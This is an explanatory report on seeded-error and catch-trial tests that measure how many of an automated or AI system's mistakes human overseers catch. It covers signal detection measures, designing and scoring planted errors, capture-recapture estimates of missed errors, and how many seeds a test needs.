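# Seeded-error and catch-trial tests of human overseers

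## What a seeded-error test measures

A seeded-error test measures how many of an automated system's mistakes are caught by an overseer, a person whose job includes catching them before they cause harm. A tester places known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the overseer's normal work and counts how many the overseer stops. For example, if the overseer is a pharmacist who checks the labels that dispensing software prints, the tester might move the decimal point in the dose on one label. A colleague will remove that label before it can reach a patient.

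Many AI systems are deployed on the assumption that a human overseer will catch their errors. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But the overseer may not catch many errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned in a briefing on automated decisions that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher working on AI in schools said that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

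### The missing denominator

An overseer who flags nothing has the same record whether the system made no mistakes or she missed all of them.

Suppose the pharmacist checks 1,000 labels in a month, flags 63 and approves 937. A colleague reviews the 63 and finds that the software got 14 wrong and 49 right. The pharmacist's approval rate is 93.7% and her override rate is 6.3%, but her manager cannot judge her from either figure. The manager would need her detection rate, which is the share of the software's errors that she catches. That rate is 100% if the software made 14 errors that month and 10% if it made 140. The pharmacy cannot calculate it from its log, because nobody noticed or counted the errors she approved.

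The manager could ask a second pharmacist to recheck all 1,000 labels, but that doubles the work, and the second pharmacist will miss some errors too. Waiting for complaints is slow, and many errors never lead to one. The pharmacist also can't learn her own detection rate from experience. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that people rely more on an AI system with each satisfactory use, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this reliance.

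Planting a known number of errors lets the tester measure what share the pharmacist catches. If the tester slips in 50 wrong labels and she catches 35, her detection rate is 70% and her miss rate is 30%. If she catches the software's own mistakes at the same rate, then the 14 she found are 70% of about 20, and about six wrong labels went out to patients. But the planted mistakes may be cruder or subtler than the software's, in which case the 70% applies only to the planted labels and the estimate of six is unreliable.

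### Other terms and neighbouring tests

A natural error is a mistake the system made on its own, such as when software prints "twice daily" on a label although the doctor wrote "once daily". Prevalence is the share of items in the workload that contain an error. If 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the prevalence is 2%. If the tester then adds 50 wrong labels, it rises to 70 in 1,050, or 6.7%. This increase matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

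A catch trial is a test item with a known correct response, which the tester mixes in among ordinary items to check attention or accuracy. Long online surveys often include one, such as "For this question, please choose 'strongly disagree'." A catch trial can also be an item with no errors, used to see whether the person flags it anyway.

In a covert test, a disguised tester presents a realistic threat or case to staff who do not know they are being tested. For example, a supermarket sends in a young-looking customer to buy wine and checks whether the cashier asks for identification. Airports can run a similar test without an actor by using threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images screeners are inspecting. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends a laboratory or a professional a set of samples for which the organiser already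 has the answers, such as ten vials of blood with known cholesterol levels. The test is "declared" if the recipient knows it is a test and "blind" if not.

### Four outcomes

Every label is either right or wrong, and the pharmacist either flags it or approves it. That makes four possible outcomes, here with the counts from her test month:

| | She flags it | She approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded error | Hit: 35 | Miss: 15 |
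| Correct label | False alarm: 49 | Correct acceptance: 937 |

Her false-alarm rate, the share of correct labels that she wrongly flags, is 49 out of 986, or about 5%. The 986 includes about six natural errors that nobody found among the 937 approved labels, but at this prevalence they are too few to matter. The 14 natural errors she caught appear in neither row. A tester who forgot to look for them would have counted them as false alarms and overstated the pharmacist's false-alarm rate.

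A detection rate uses only the top row of the table. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout*, which adapts notes by the psychologist David Heeger, shows how this can mislead. A commission in Boston reviewed 10,000 medical cases and judged that doctors had handled 100 of them badly enough to justify a malpractice suit. Only 20 of those led to one. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others concluded that patients sue too rarely, but the figures leave out how many patients sued in the other 9,900 cases. If 9,000 of them did, then patients sued in 91% of the acceptable cases and 20% of the bad ones, and it would be hard to argue that there should be more lawsuits.

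A detection rate is easy to inflate when it is reported without a false-alarm rate. A pharmacist who flags every label catches 100% of the seeded errors without reading any labels. An overseer who suspects that a test is under way can also raise her detection rate by sending back whatever looks slightly odd, and only the false-alarm rate will show that she has done so.

### Sensitivity and criterion

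Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well a person can tell errors from correct items and how readily they flag items. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a standard introduction. In the theory, each item gives the overseer an impression of how wrong it seems, which can be represented as a number. Wrong items produce higher numbers on average, but the numbers vary, and some correct items seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. The overseer flags an item when its number passes her criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before flagging.

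In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, the numbers for ordinary items form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those for targets form an identical curve around 2. A person with a cut-off at 0.5 catches 93.32% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 30.85% of the ordinary items. Both percentages fall if she raises the cut-off and rise if she lowers it. She can catch more targets while raising fewer false alarms only if the curves overlap less, for instance because she has better information about each item.

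The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The position of her cut-off relative to the point where the curves cross is c, the usual measure of the criterion. A tester can calculate both from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and percentages below 50 give negative values. For the pharmacist, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(5%) is −1.645. Her d′ is 0.524 + 1.645, or about 2.17, and her c is half of 1.645 − 0.524, or about 0.56. A d′ of 0 would mean she could not tell wrong labels from right ones. A positive c means she leans towards approving labels, and a negative c means she leans towards flagging them.

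Next to three imaginary colleagues she looks like this:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Colleague A | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Colleague B | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Colleague C | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.64 |

The pharmacist has the lowest detection rate, but none of the three is better than she is at telling wrong labels from right ones. C cannot tell them apart at all, despite sharing the highest detection rate.

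How a manager should respond to a poor result depends on whether the cause is sensitivity or the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually their criterion has changed but their sensitivity has not, so the remedies that help them would fail if the cause were reduced sensitivity.

No single criterion is correct for every job. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best one depends on how common the signals are, on the person's sensitivity, and on the harms and benefits of each outcome. At a prevalence of 2% there are 49 correct labels for every wrong one, so under the usual formula a neutral criterion (c = 0) is best only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The pharmacist's criterion of 0.56 would be best if a miss were about 15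 times as bad. Missing a tenfold overdose seems far worse than that, so she ought to flag more labels.

Stanislaw and Todorov stress that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and have the same spread. They add that the equal-spread assumption is particularly doubtful, and that a tester cannot check either assumption from yes-or-no answers. Checking them requires graded answers, such as "certainly wrong" or "probably wrong". The formula also fails for somebody who catches every error or never raises a false alarm, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. It is prudent to publish the raw counts next to d′ and c, and to be wary of comparing overseers whose criteria differ greatly.

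### The theory applied to AI oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this framework to human oversight of AI. They argue that oversight cannot work unless overseers reliably detect errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person may each affect an overseer's sensitivity or her readiness to report an error. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on this idea and divide monitoring into three conditions: the overseer must have access to the relevant cues, notice them, and interpret them correctly. A low d′ could result from a failure of any of these. For example, a pharmacist who never sees the doctor's original prescription will miss a wrong dose however carefully she reads the label.

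Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, but a tester can plant these only after choosing a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a company that sells software for selecting job candidates and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether an overseer at a firm using the software would have to accept that standard. A tester can be confident that a planted wrong dose is an error, but whether a shortlist is unfair depends on the standard the tester chose, so the detection rate for unfair shortlists measures agreement with the tester's view.

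Some experiments report d′ and c for people working with AI advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, while others had help based on output from the language model GPT-4, which the researchers had set to be right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that received a recommendation than among people working alone, which means that people given a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present. A fourth group, which explored the AI's evidence without getting a recommendation, showed no significant shift. The results suggest that AI advice can change how much evidence people require even when accuracy scores stay flat. They don't give a detection rate for AI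 errors, because a hit in this experiment meant spotting a theme.

Studies differ in which response they count as "yes", and the sign of c depends on that choice. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people sort correct advice from incorrect, a negative c means a tendency to accept the advice, whereas for the pharmacist it means a tendency to flag. A reader who compares the two values without checking the definitions will get the comparison backwards.

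An overseer's own account of how watchful she is can't adequately replace a count of the errors she catches. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online classify images with the help of mock AI advice, which became much less accurate for part of the experiment. Participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions. In both groups, self-reported trust in the advice rose after its quality had dropped.

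### What the test leaves out

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, note that researchers consider spotting and correcting mistakes a crucial part of oversight, but that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Seeding errors into real work makes the test less artificial, but it still measures only whether the overseer notices them.

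Noticing an error does no good if the reviewer cannot act on it. Gaube and colleagues write that intervening also takes authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and an option that is available and affordable at that moment. Kasneci and Kasneci describe workplaces that keep a nominal human reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority to do the job. If a pharmacist can mark a label as doubtful but the machine dispenses the medicine anyway, she may score 100% on a seeded-error test without protecting any patients.

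Some errors also never show up in a single item. Gaube and colleagues distinguish checking outputs one at a time from watching a system over days or weeks, which is how an organisation would notice that a model is slowly getting worse or treats one group of people differently from another. A test with fifty planted labels measures only one-at-a-time checking.

An overseer can notice a seeded error and still correct it wrongly. The pharmacist may see that 10 mg is wrong and change it to 5 mg when the doctor had ordered 1 mg. This counts as a hit, but the patient would still get five times the dose the doctor ordered. A tester can measure this by asking for a correction with each flag and scoring it separately. If the pharmacist flagged 35 of 50 seeded errors and 28 of her corrections were right, she caught 70% of the errors and fixed 56%.

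## How to design a seeded-error test

The pharmacist's score depends heavily on which 50 wrong labels the test designer chooses. If all 50 had misplaced decimal points, her detection rate would probably be very different than if all 50 lacked allergy warnings.

Some of the most detailed accounts of making seeded errors come from researchers who plant them in scientific papers to test AI reviewers. The AI reviewers' detection rates don't show how many errors a human overseer would catch. But the researchers describe how they made the errors and what went wrong, and anyone testing people is likely to have the same problems.

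### Error types and their proportions

A tester needs a list of the kinds of error the system makes, preferably with a count of each. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, spread evenly across a list of 62 kinds. Litvak acknowledges that this is a weakness, because nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers, and the kinds that AI reviewers miss may be the common or important ones.

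The mix of error types matters because detection rates can differ widely between types. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers. In the astrophysics papers, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, working from detailed instructions, caught 91.1% of the numerical errors but only 26.7% of the false statements about cited work. At those rates, it would score 78% on a test with four numerical errors for every citation error, and 40% if the proportions were reversed.

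It is therefore safer to report a rate for each type of error, and to weight the types by how common they are in real work when calculating an overall rate. The weights usually come from audits and complaints, which over-represent the errors that people notice. To correct for this, Litvak considers counting each error found as ten if reviewers catch only 10% of that type, but this doesn't work for a type that nobody ever catches.

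### Making the errors

The most realistic seed is a mistake the system really made, which the tester puts back into the workload. But a tester can only replay mistakes that somebody found, and these are probably easier to spot than the rest. Records of the mistakes may also be vague. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of planted errors in machine-learning papers, does not use withdrawn papers, partly because withdrawal notices often fail to specify the error.

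A tester can instead edit a correct output. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, recommends pairing each verified case with a copy in which exactly one fact differs, because otherwise it is hard to tell what the reviewer reacted to. Lavinda's own pilot, which gave a chatbot the results of a student chemistry experiment, accidentally introduced a second difference. In one version, the experiment was supposed to have used too little hydrogen peroxide. The text described the amount as about one equivalent, but the volume it gave works out to 0.83 equivalents. A reviewer could have spotted that mismatch without noticing the intended error.

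Editing can also leave clues that a natural error would not. Suppose the tester changes "one tablet a day" to "two tablets a day" on a label for a 30-day supply, but leaves the quantity at 30 tablets. The pharmacist can catch this by division. If the software had misread the prescription, it would probably have printed 60 tablets, and the numbers on the label would have matched. Airport testers have a related problem with artefacts in projected threat images.

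Language models can write seeded errors in bulk, but most may be unusable. Xi and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5 to undermine the main claims of published papers. In early trials, the models sometimes produced superficial or stylistic mistakes, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to require a conceptual flaw. They then discarded an error if the model that wrote it judged it too easy or could find it. This left 39% of Gemini's 4,025 errors and 7% of GPT 5's 9,154.

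Some seeds are not errors at all. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a five-step process:

1. A program lists the places in a paper where an error could go.
2. A language model writes a false replacement for some of them and explains why each is wrong.
3. A second program drops edits that overlap or break the formatting.
4. A checker removes edits that look like typing mistakes or do not make the paper wrong.
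5. The remaining edits go into the paper.

The researchers checked 40 of the surviving seeds by hand and judged 33 to be valid errors, two to be no error and five to be ambiguous. An overseer who caught all 33 and approved the other seven would score 82.5% on those seeds without missing any clear errors. Before the test, at least one expert who did not write the seeds should check every seed.

Omissions seem to be the hardest seeds to make well. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the AI reviewers caught almost all of them. Better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. For example, Litvak removed a statistical transformation that one paper's analysis needed, and the sentence in another that explained how the main measure was calculated. Together, the AI systems caught 93 of the final 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak had deleted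 one paper's statement that the researchers reported every measure they took, and none of the AI reviews mentioned that some measures might be unreported.

An omission leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong, so the reviewer has to know what should be there. A test with only inserted mistakes will probably overstate how well an overseer protects people from a system that leaves things out. Correct documents also leave things out, so an expert should confirm that a careful overseer would object to each seeded omission. Litvak spot-checked the errors but did not verify all 100 by hand, and admits some unease about this.

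### How subtle the errors should be

Zubeldia and colleagues made their errors subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error was a mismatch in the second decimal place between a paper's summary and its main text, a clear one was a pair of swapped digits, and a blatant one was a set of percentages that added up to more than 100. Almost every system caught more errors as they became more blatant, so a tester can raise or lower the detection rate by choosing how blatant the errors are.

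If the seeds are too easy, everybody scores close to 100% and the test cannot separate good overseers from mediocre ones. Filtering out easy seeds, as Xi and colleagues did, helps to rank reviewers but not to estimate how many real errors get through, because real errors include easy ones. The best reviewer in their benchmark found 39.1% of the errors, a figure that partly reflects how strictly they filtered.

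To estimate real performance, testers should seed errors that are about as subtle as the system's own mistakes. It helps to grade subtlety by something they can check, such as how many documents the overseer must open to discover the error. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their subtlety levels are comparable only within one type of error, so a "subtle" citation error may be much harder to find than a "subtle" numerical one. Testers should also record harm separately from subtlety, because one easily overlooked decimal point can cause a tenfold overdose.

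### Seeding rate and notice

A high seeding rate shortens the test but makes errors more common than they are in normal work. The pharmacist's 50 seeds more than tripled the prevalence, so she may miss a larger share of errors in an ordinary month than she did in the test. At five seeds per 1,000 labels, the prevalence would rise only from 2% to 2.5%, but planting 50 seeds would take ten months. The length of a test therefore depends largely on how many seeds it needs, which the next section covers.

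Seeds may also affect each other. Zubeldia and colleagues put only four errors in each copy of a paper, to keep the error density closer to that of a real paper. The severity of the other errors in a copy made no measurable difference to whether a reviewer caught a given error. But the researchers lacked the resources to test copies with a single error, so they cannot rule out that the mere presence of other errors matters. It is also sensible to place seeds at random times, so that human overseers don't learn when to expect them.

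Telling overseers about the test can make them more alert. Gerald Weinberg, who in 1970 proposed planting bugs in programs, wanted this effect. He thought programmers would be more motivated if they knew that somebody else had put errors in their program. The extra alertness is useful for training, but it distorts a measurement of ordinary vigilance. In Lavinda's pilot, the chatbot noticed three of five planted deviations when asked for a routine evaluation, and all five after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. This was a single run with a chatbot, but a warning could easily have a similar effect on people.

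A completely secret test gives overseers no warning, but staff who discover it may feel deceived, and word will spread. A reasonable compromise is to tell overseers that seeded errors may appear at any time during the year, without giving dates or numbers. If an organisation runs the test permanently, any extra alertness becomes part of the normal job, and the measured rate includes it.

### What counts as a catch

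An overseer can flag a seeded item for the wrong reason. If a label has the wrong dose but the pharmacist returns it because the barcode is smudged, she has not caught the error, although the patient is safe for now. *ProReviewer* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on papers with one planted logical error each, notes that a scorer may wrongly credit a comment that addresses the flawed claim but does not identify the error. Nguyen and colleagues count a catch only if the reviewer quotes the right passage and correctly explains the error.

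Scores also depend on how many flags the tester allows. Xi and colleagues count an error as found if any of the passages a model returns, up to ten, matches the faulty text. GPT 5 scored 39.1% with ten passages, 19.2% with its top three and 9.0% with only its first choice. They also limited the length of each passage, because a model could otherwise score well by highlighting the whole paper. A pharmacist could do much the same by writing "check dose, name and warnings" on every label.

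A test should score correction separately from detection. Another of Lavinda's cases gave an ingredient as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. When challenged, the chatbot identified the wrong unit but kept its original yield of 51.2%, although the correct figure was about 55.5%.

Scoring involves judgement even when the answer is known. Xi and colleagues' human annotators disagreed in 32 of 285 cases about whether a model had identified the planted error. A tester can reduce such disputes by writing an answer card for each seed beforehand. The card should state what is wrong, where the evidence is, and which corrections are acceptable. Two people should then score each response without knowing whose it is.

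### Measuring false alarms

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors and made 704 comments, while the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30 and made 125. Without checking the comments, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from skill and how much from a lower threshold for commenting.

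Zubeldia and colleagues also gave every reviewer an unaltered copy of each paper. Real papers contain natural errors, so the team used AI judges and software checks to decide which complaints about these copies were clearly false. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of a reviewer's flags that are false, whereas the false-alarm rate in this report is the share of correct items that a reviewer flags. In the pharmacist's test month, 78% of her flags on unseeded labels were false (49 of 63), but she wrongly flagged only about 5% of correct labels. Comparing studies therefore requires checking which rate each one reports.

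The cleanest way to measure false alarms is to include items that experts have verified as correct. If each correct item matches a seeded item except for the error, the tester can tell whether overseers flag the seeded version because of its error or because of something else about the case.

### Feedback, release and the use of results

Immediate feedback helps overseers learn from their misses, but it also teaches them what seeds look like. When the goal is measurement, it is usually better to hold feedback until the test ends. An overseer may then repeat a dangerous mistake for weeks, so the tester should step in sooner if a serious pattern of mistakes appears.

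Missed seeds can cause real harm. QATestLab's *What Is Software Bug Seeding?*, a blog post from a software-testing company, says the main problem with the method is forgetting to remove the seeds. It advises planting them only in separate copies of a program and checking twice before release. Relying on the pharmacist's colleague to remove seeded labels by hand is a weak safeguard because one forgotten label could poison somebody. It is safer to put seeds in fictitious cases and have the software block those cases from release, whatever the overseer decides.

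The purpose of the test affects how people behave in it. If managers discipline overseers for missing seeds, the overseers have reason to flag anything slightly odd and to warn each other about seeds they have spotted. Certifying individuals requires many more seeds per person, and the seeds must stay secret. Training requires neither the extra seeds nor the secrecy, but overseers may later recognise seeds they practised on, so training and measurement need separate sets. Litvak published all 100 planted errors, accepting that this ruins them for future testing, because a new set should be easy to make.

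### Estimating the errors that remain

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed using seeded errors to estimate how many natural ones a program contained. A software-testing guide from the US National Bureau of Standards, or NBS, gives his formula:

E = I × S / K

Here S is the number of seeded errors, K is the number of seeded errors that testers found, I is the number of natural errors they found, and E is the estimated total number of natural errors. For the pharmacist, E is 14 × 50 / 35, or 20. She caught 14 natural errors, so she probably missed about six.

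Biologists use a similar method to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, tag them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch. If a fifth of that batch has tags, the tagged fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, explains that seeding replaces the first catch with marked animals from elsewhere. The pharmacist caught 49 errors, including 35 of the 50 marked ones. If marked errors also make up 35/49 of all the errors, the total is 70, of which 20 are natural.

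The estimate depends on seeded and natural errors being equally easy to catch. If the biologists add tame fish that swim straight into the net, they will underestimate the number of wild fish, and seeds that are too easy to catch lead to the same underestimate of natural errors. The table below shows what might have happened in the pharmacist's month. In every row she catches 35 of the 50 seeds and 14 natural errors, so the formula always gives 20 natural errors, with six remaining.

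| Share of natural errors she catches | Natural errors that month | Wrong labels that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% | 28 | 14 |
| 35% | 40 | 26 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 |

If natural errors are half as likely to be caught as the seeds, the formula estimates only half their true number, and the undercount can't be detected from the test results.

Natural errors also differ in difficulty, and the Polytechnic report points out that if testers can find only the easier bugs, the estimate covers only those. One remedy is to sort errors into classes by difficulty and plant seeds in the same proportions as the natural errors. In the report's example, a program contains 2,000 errors, including 100 seeds, of which 60 are easy, 30 medium and 10 hard. A tester finds 580 errors, of which 29 are seeds. The estimate is 580 × 100 / 29, or exactly 2,000, even though the tester found none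 of the hard errors. This method works only if someone already knows what share of the natural errors is hard.

If the proportions are unknown, the tester can make a separate estimate for each type. Suppose the pharmacist caught 24 of 25 seeded wrong doses and 11 of 25 seeded missing warnings, and her 14 natural catches were six wrong doses and eight missing warnings. The formula then gives about six natural dose errors and 18 natural missing warnings. The total is about 24 natural errors, with ten still uncaught, whereas the combined estimate was 20, with six uncaught. Within each type, seeded and natural errors must still be equally hard to catch.

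*A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance* (Isoda, 1995) concludes that the method cannot be used in the final phase of software testing, because it is very difficult to make enough seeds equivalent to the bugs still in the program. Those bugs have survived every earlier check. An overseer is in a similar position to a tester in that phase when they see an AI system's output only after other checks have removed the obvious mistakes.

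Even with good seeds, the result is only an estimate. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that methods of this kind sometimes give extremely high or low estimates of the number of defects in software. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method. Testers should publish these limits with the estimate.

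### A specimen design

Suppose a language model drafts housing-benefit decisions for an office, and ten caseworkers review them. Each caseworker reviews 25 drafts a day, approving each one or returning it with a correction. An earlier audit found that about 4% of the drafts were wrong before review. The office wants to know how many of these errors its caseworkers catch.

**Errors.** The test lasts eight weeks, during which the caseworkers review 10,000 real drafts. The office prepares 100 seeds:

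| Type | Example | Share of errors in the audit | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | The draft uses a rent of £610, but the lease says £670 | 40% | 30 |
| Wrong rule | The draft applies last year's savings limit | 30% | 25 |
| Omission | The draft leaves out a disability supplement | 20% | 30 |
| Wrong person | The draft counts a lodger's wages as the claimant's | 10% | 15 |

The test includes extra planted omissions because the auditors probably missed some, and because a reliable rate for omissions requires more of them. The results will show each error type separately, along with an overall rate calculated using the audit shares.

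To create the seeded errors, staff copy closed cases and replace all identifying details. For a wrong figure, they give the model a lease with the wrong rent, let it write the decision, and then put the correct lease in the file. The wrong rent then appears throughout the draft, as it would in a natural error. For an omission, they withhold the medical letter while the model writes and put it back afterwards. They match the seeded errors to the audited errors by the number of documents a caseworker must open to find the mistake.

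The office asks two senior caseworkers, neither of whom made the seeds, to check each one, and it replaces any they dispute. A third senior caseworker then tries to tell apart 30 seeds and 30 natural errors found in the audit. If she is right much more than half the time, the seeds contain clues and the staff must revise them.

Each seeded error has a correct twin, a case with the same facts but a correct decision, which goes to a different caseworker. Every caseworker gets ten seeded errors and ten correct twins at random times over 40 working days. These 200 extra cases raise the prevalence of errors from 4% to 4.9%.

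**Notice and feedback.** The office tells caseworkers and their union that it will plant test cases sometime during the year, but not the dates or the number of cases. In the week after the test ends, the office shows each caseworker the seeds she missed, explains them, and uses them as training material.

**Scoring.** Two scorers who cannot see the caseworker's name record whether she returned the draft, identified the planted error and reached the right decision. A catch requires both returning the draft and identifying the error. The office reports correct decisions separately and calculates the false-alarm rate from the correct twins. Senior staff also check every real draft that caseworkers return and count the natural errors the caseworkers caught.

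**Containment.** The payment and letter systems accept only case numbers on a list of real claims, which includes no test cases. If either system cannot read the list, it sends nothing. The telephone numbers in the test files ring at the test coordinator's desk, in case a caseworker calls a claimant. The coordinator accounts for every test case each evening and stops the test if one has escaped.

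The office uses the results to improve training and the review screen. It does not use them to discipline or certify anybody, because ten seeded errors per person are too few to judge an individual. It decides in advance that if caseworkers catch fewer than 60% of the omissions, it will show a checklist of the claimant's documents beside every draft and repeat the test.

**Checking the assumption.** After the test, senior staff recheck a random sample of 400 real drafts that caseworkers approved. Suppose the caseworkers caught 70% of the seeds, after weighting, and 210 natural errors. Mills's formula then gives a total of 300 natural errors, so 90 remain, in about 1% of the approved drafts. Senior staff should therefore find about four errors in their sample. If they find eight, the caseworkers probably missed nearer 190 errors and caught only about half, which would mean the seeds were too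 easy. But the difference could be partly due to chance, so the office should recheck more drafts before deciding.

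## How many seeded errors are needed

Chance affects the seeded-error test as well as the recheck that follows it. The overseer either catches or misses each seed, and the probability of a catch equals the overseer's detection rate. An overseer who catches 70% of errors in the long run might catch 11 of 20 seeds in one test and 17 of 20 in the next.

### What a small test shows

If an overseer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the best single estimate of her detection rate is 70%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so she may be missing anywhere from about one in eight errors to more than half of them.

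This is the "exact" or Clopper–Pearson interval. Lu (2020) explains how to calculate it in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The lower end is the detection rate at which she would catch 14 or more of the 20 seeds 2.5% of the time, which is 45.7%. The upper end is the rate at which she would catch 14 or fewer 2.5% of the time, which is 88.1%. If a tester repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

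Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

Here n is the number of seeds. For 14 out of 20, the formula gives 50% to 90%, which is close to the exact interval. But for an overseer who catches all 20, it gives exactly 100% with no margin of error, though 20 seeds can't show that she catches every error. Lu advises against the formula for small samples. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, points out that the exact interval is longer than the approximate ones, so a tester needs more seeds to reach a given precision. The extra seeds are probably worth it for a safety claim, because an approximate interval can contain the true rate less than 95% of the time.

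Precision improves slowly as the test grows:

| Seeds | Caught | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 46% to 88% |
| 50 | 35 | 55% to 82% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 79% |
| 500 | 350 | 66% to 74% |

The second row is the pharmacist's test. To halve the width of the interval, a tester needs about four times as many seeds. Lu gives a formula for planning, in which p is a guess at the detection rate and δ is the acceptable margin of error:

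n ≥ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / δ²

If the guessed rate is 70%, a margin of ten percentage points takes 81 seeds and a margin of five points takes 323. A tester with no idea of the rate should use 50%, which requires the most seeds, 97 and 385 for the same two margins.

A pass mark does not make a small test more informative. In one of Lu's examples, a detector is required to detect at least 95% of samples, and it fails the test if it detects 16 or fewer of 20. A detector with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 1.6% chance of failing. But a detector with a true rate of 80% has a 41% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 70% has an 11% chance.

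The housing-benefit office has a similar problem with its 30 seeded omissions. It plans to introduce a checklist if the caseworkers catch fewer than 60% of them. If their true catch rate is 70%, there is about an 8% chance that they will score below 60% and get a checklist they don't need. If it is only 50%, there is about an 18% chance that they will score 60% or more and not get one.

### The zero-miss rule

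Lu's detector passes unless the test shows that it is bad, but a hospital might reasonably rely on a pharmacist only if the test shows that she catches more than 95% of wrong doses.

Suppose her true rate is exactly 95%, so she is not quite good enough. She has a 95% chance of catching the first seed, a 0.95 × 0.95 chance of catching the first two, and a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching all n. The hospital wants this last probability to be 5% or less, so that a pharmacist who is not good enough will rarely pass. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), which is 58.4. She must therefore catch 59 seeds out of 59. For any required detection rate p, the rule is:

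n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

Engineers call this a success-run test. The trade magazine Quality Digest derives it the same way and gives 59 trials for a required rate of 95%. For a required rate of 90%, the US Army Research Laboratory report *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010) shows that 28 trials are just too few, because 0.9²⁸ is 5.2%, but 29 are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. Showing a rate above 99% takes 299 seeds.

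The tester can allow some misses in exchange for a longer test:

| Detection rate to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Over 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Over 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Regulators use the middle row. The FDA's *Pre-Storage Leukocyte Reduction of Whole Blood and Blood Components Intended for Transfusion* (2012) is guidance for blood banks that filter white cells out of donated blood. It recommends 95% confidence that more than 95% of filtered units meet the standard. It suggests sampling 60 units with no failures, 94 with at most one, or 124 with at most two. Its appendix gives the unrounded figures for the first two, 59 and 93.

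If there are no failures, 29 trials show 90% reliability with 95% confidence, and 45 trials show 95% reliability with 90% confidence. The detection rate and the confidence level are easy to confuse, and Collins swaps them in the summary of the report, which states that 29 trials without a failure show 95% reliability with 90% confidence.

Good overseers will often fail a test that allows no misses. Someone who catches 99% of errors has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 seeds. Her chance of passing rises to 76% if she may miss one of 93 seeds, and to 87% if she may miss two of 124. So the hospital should not conclude from a failed test that an overseer's catch rate is below 95%.

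The tester must choose how many errors to seed and how many misses to allow before starting. If a blood bank plans to test 94 units and the first 60 are fine, the FDA does not let it stop there. A tester who can switch plans midway gives a weak overseer several chances to pass.

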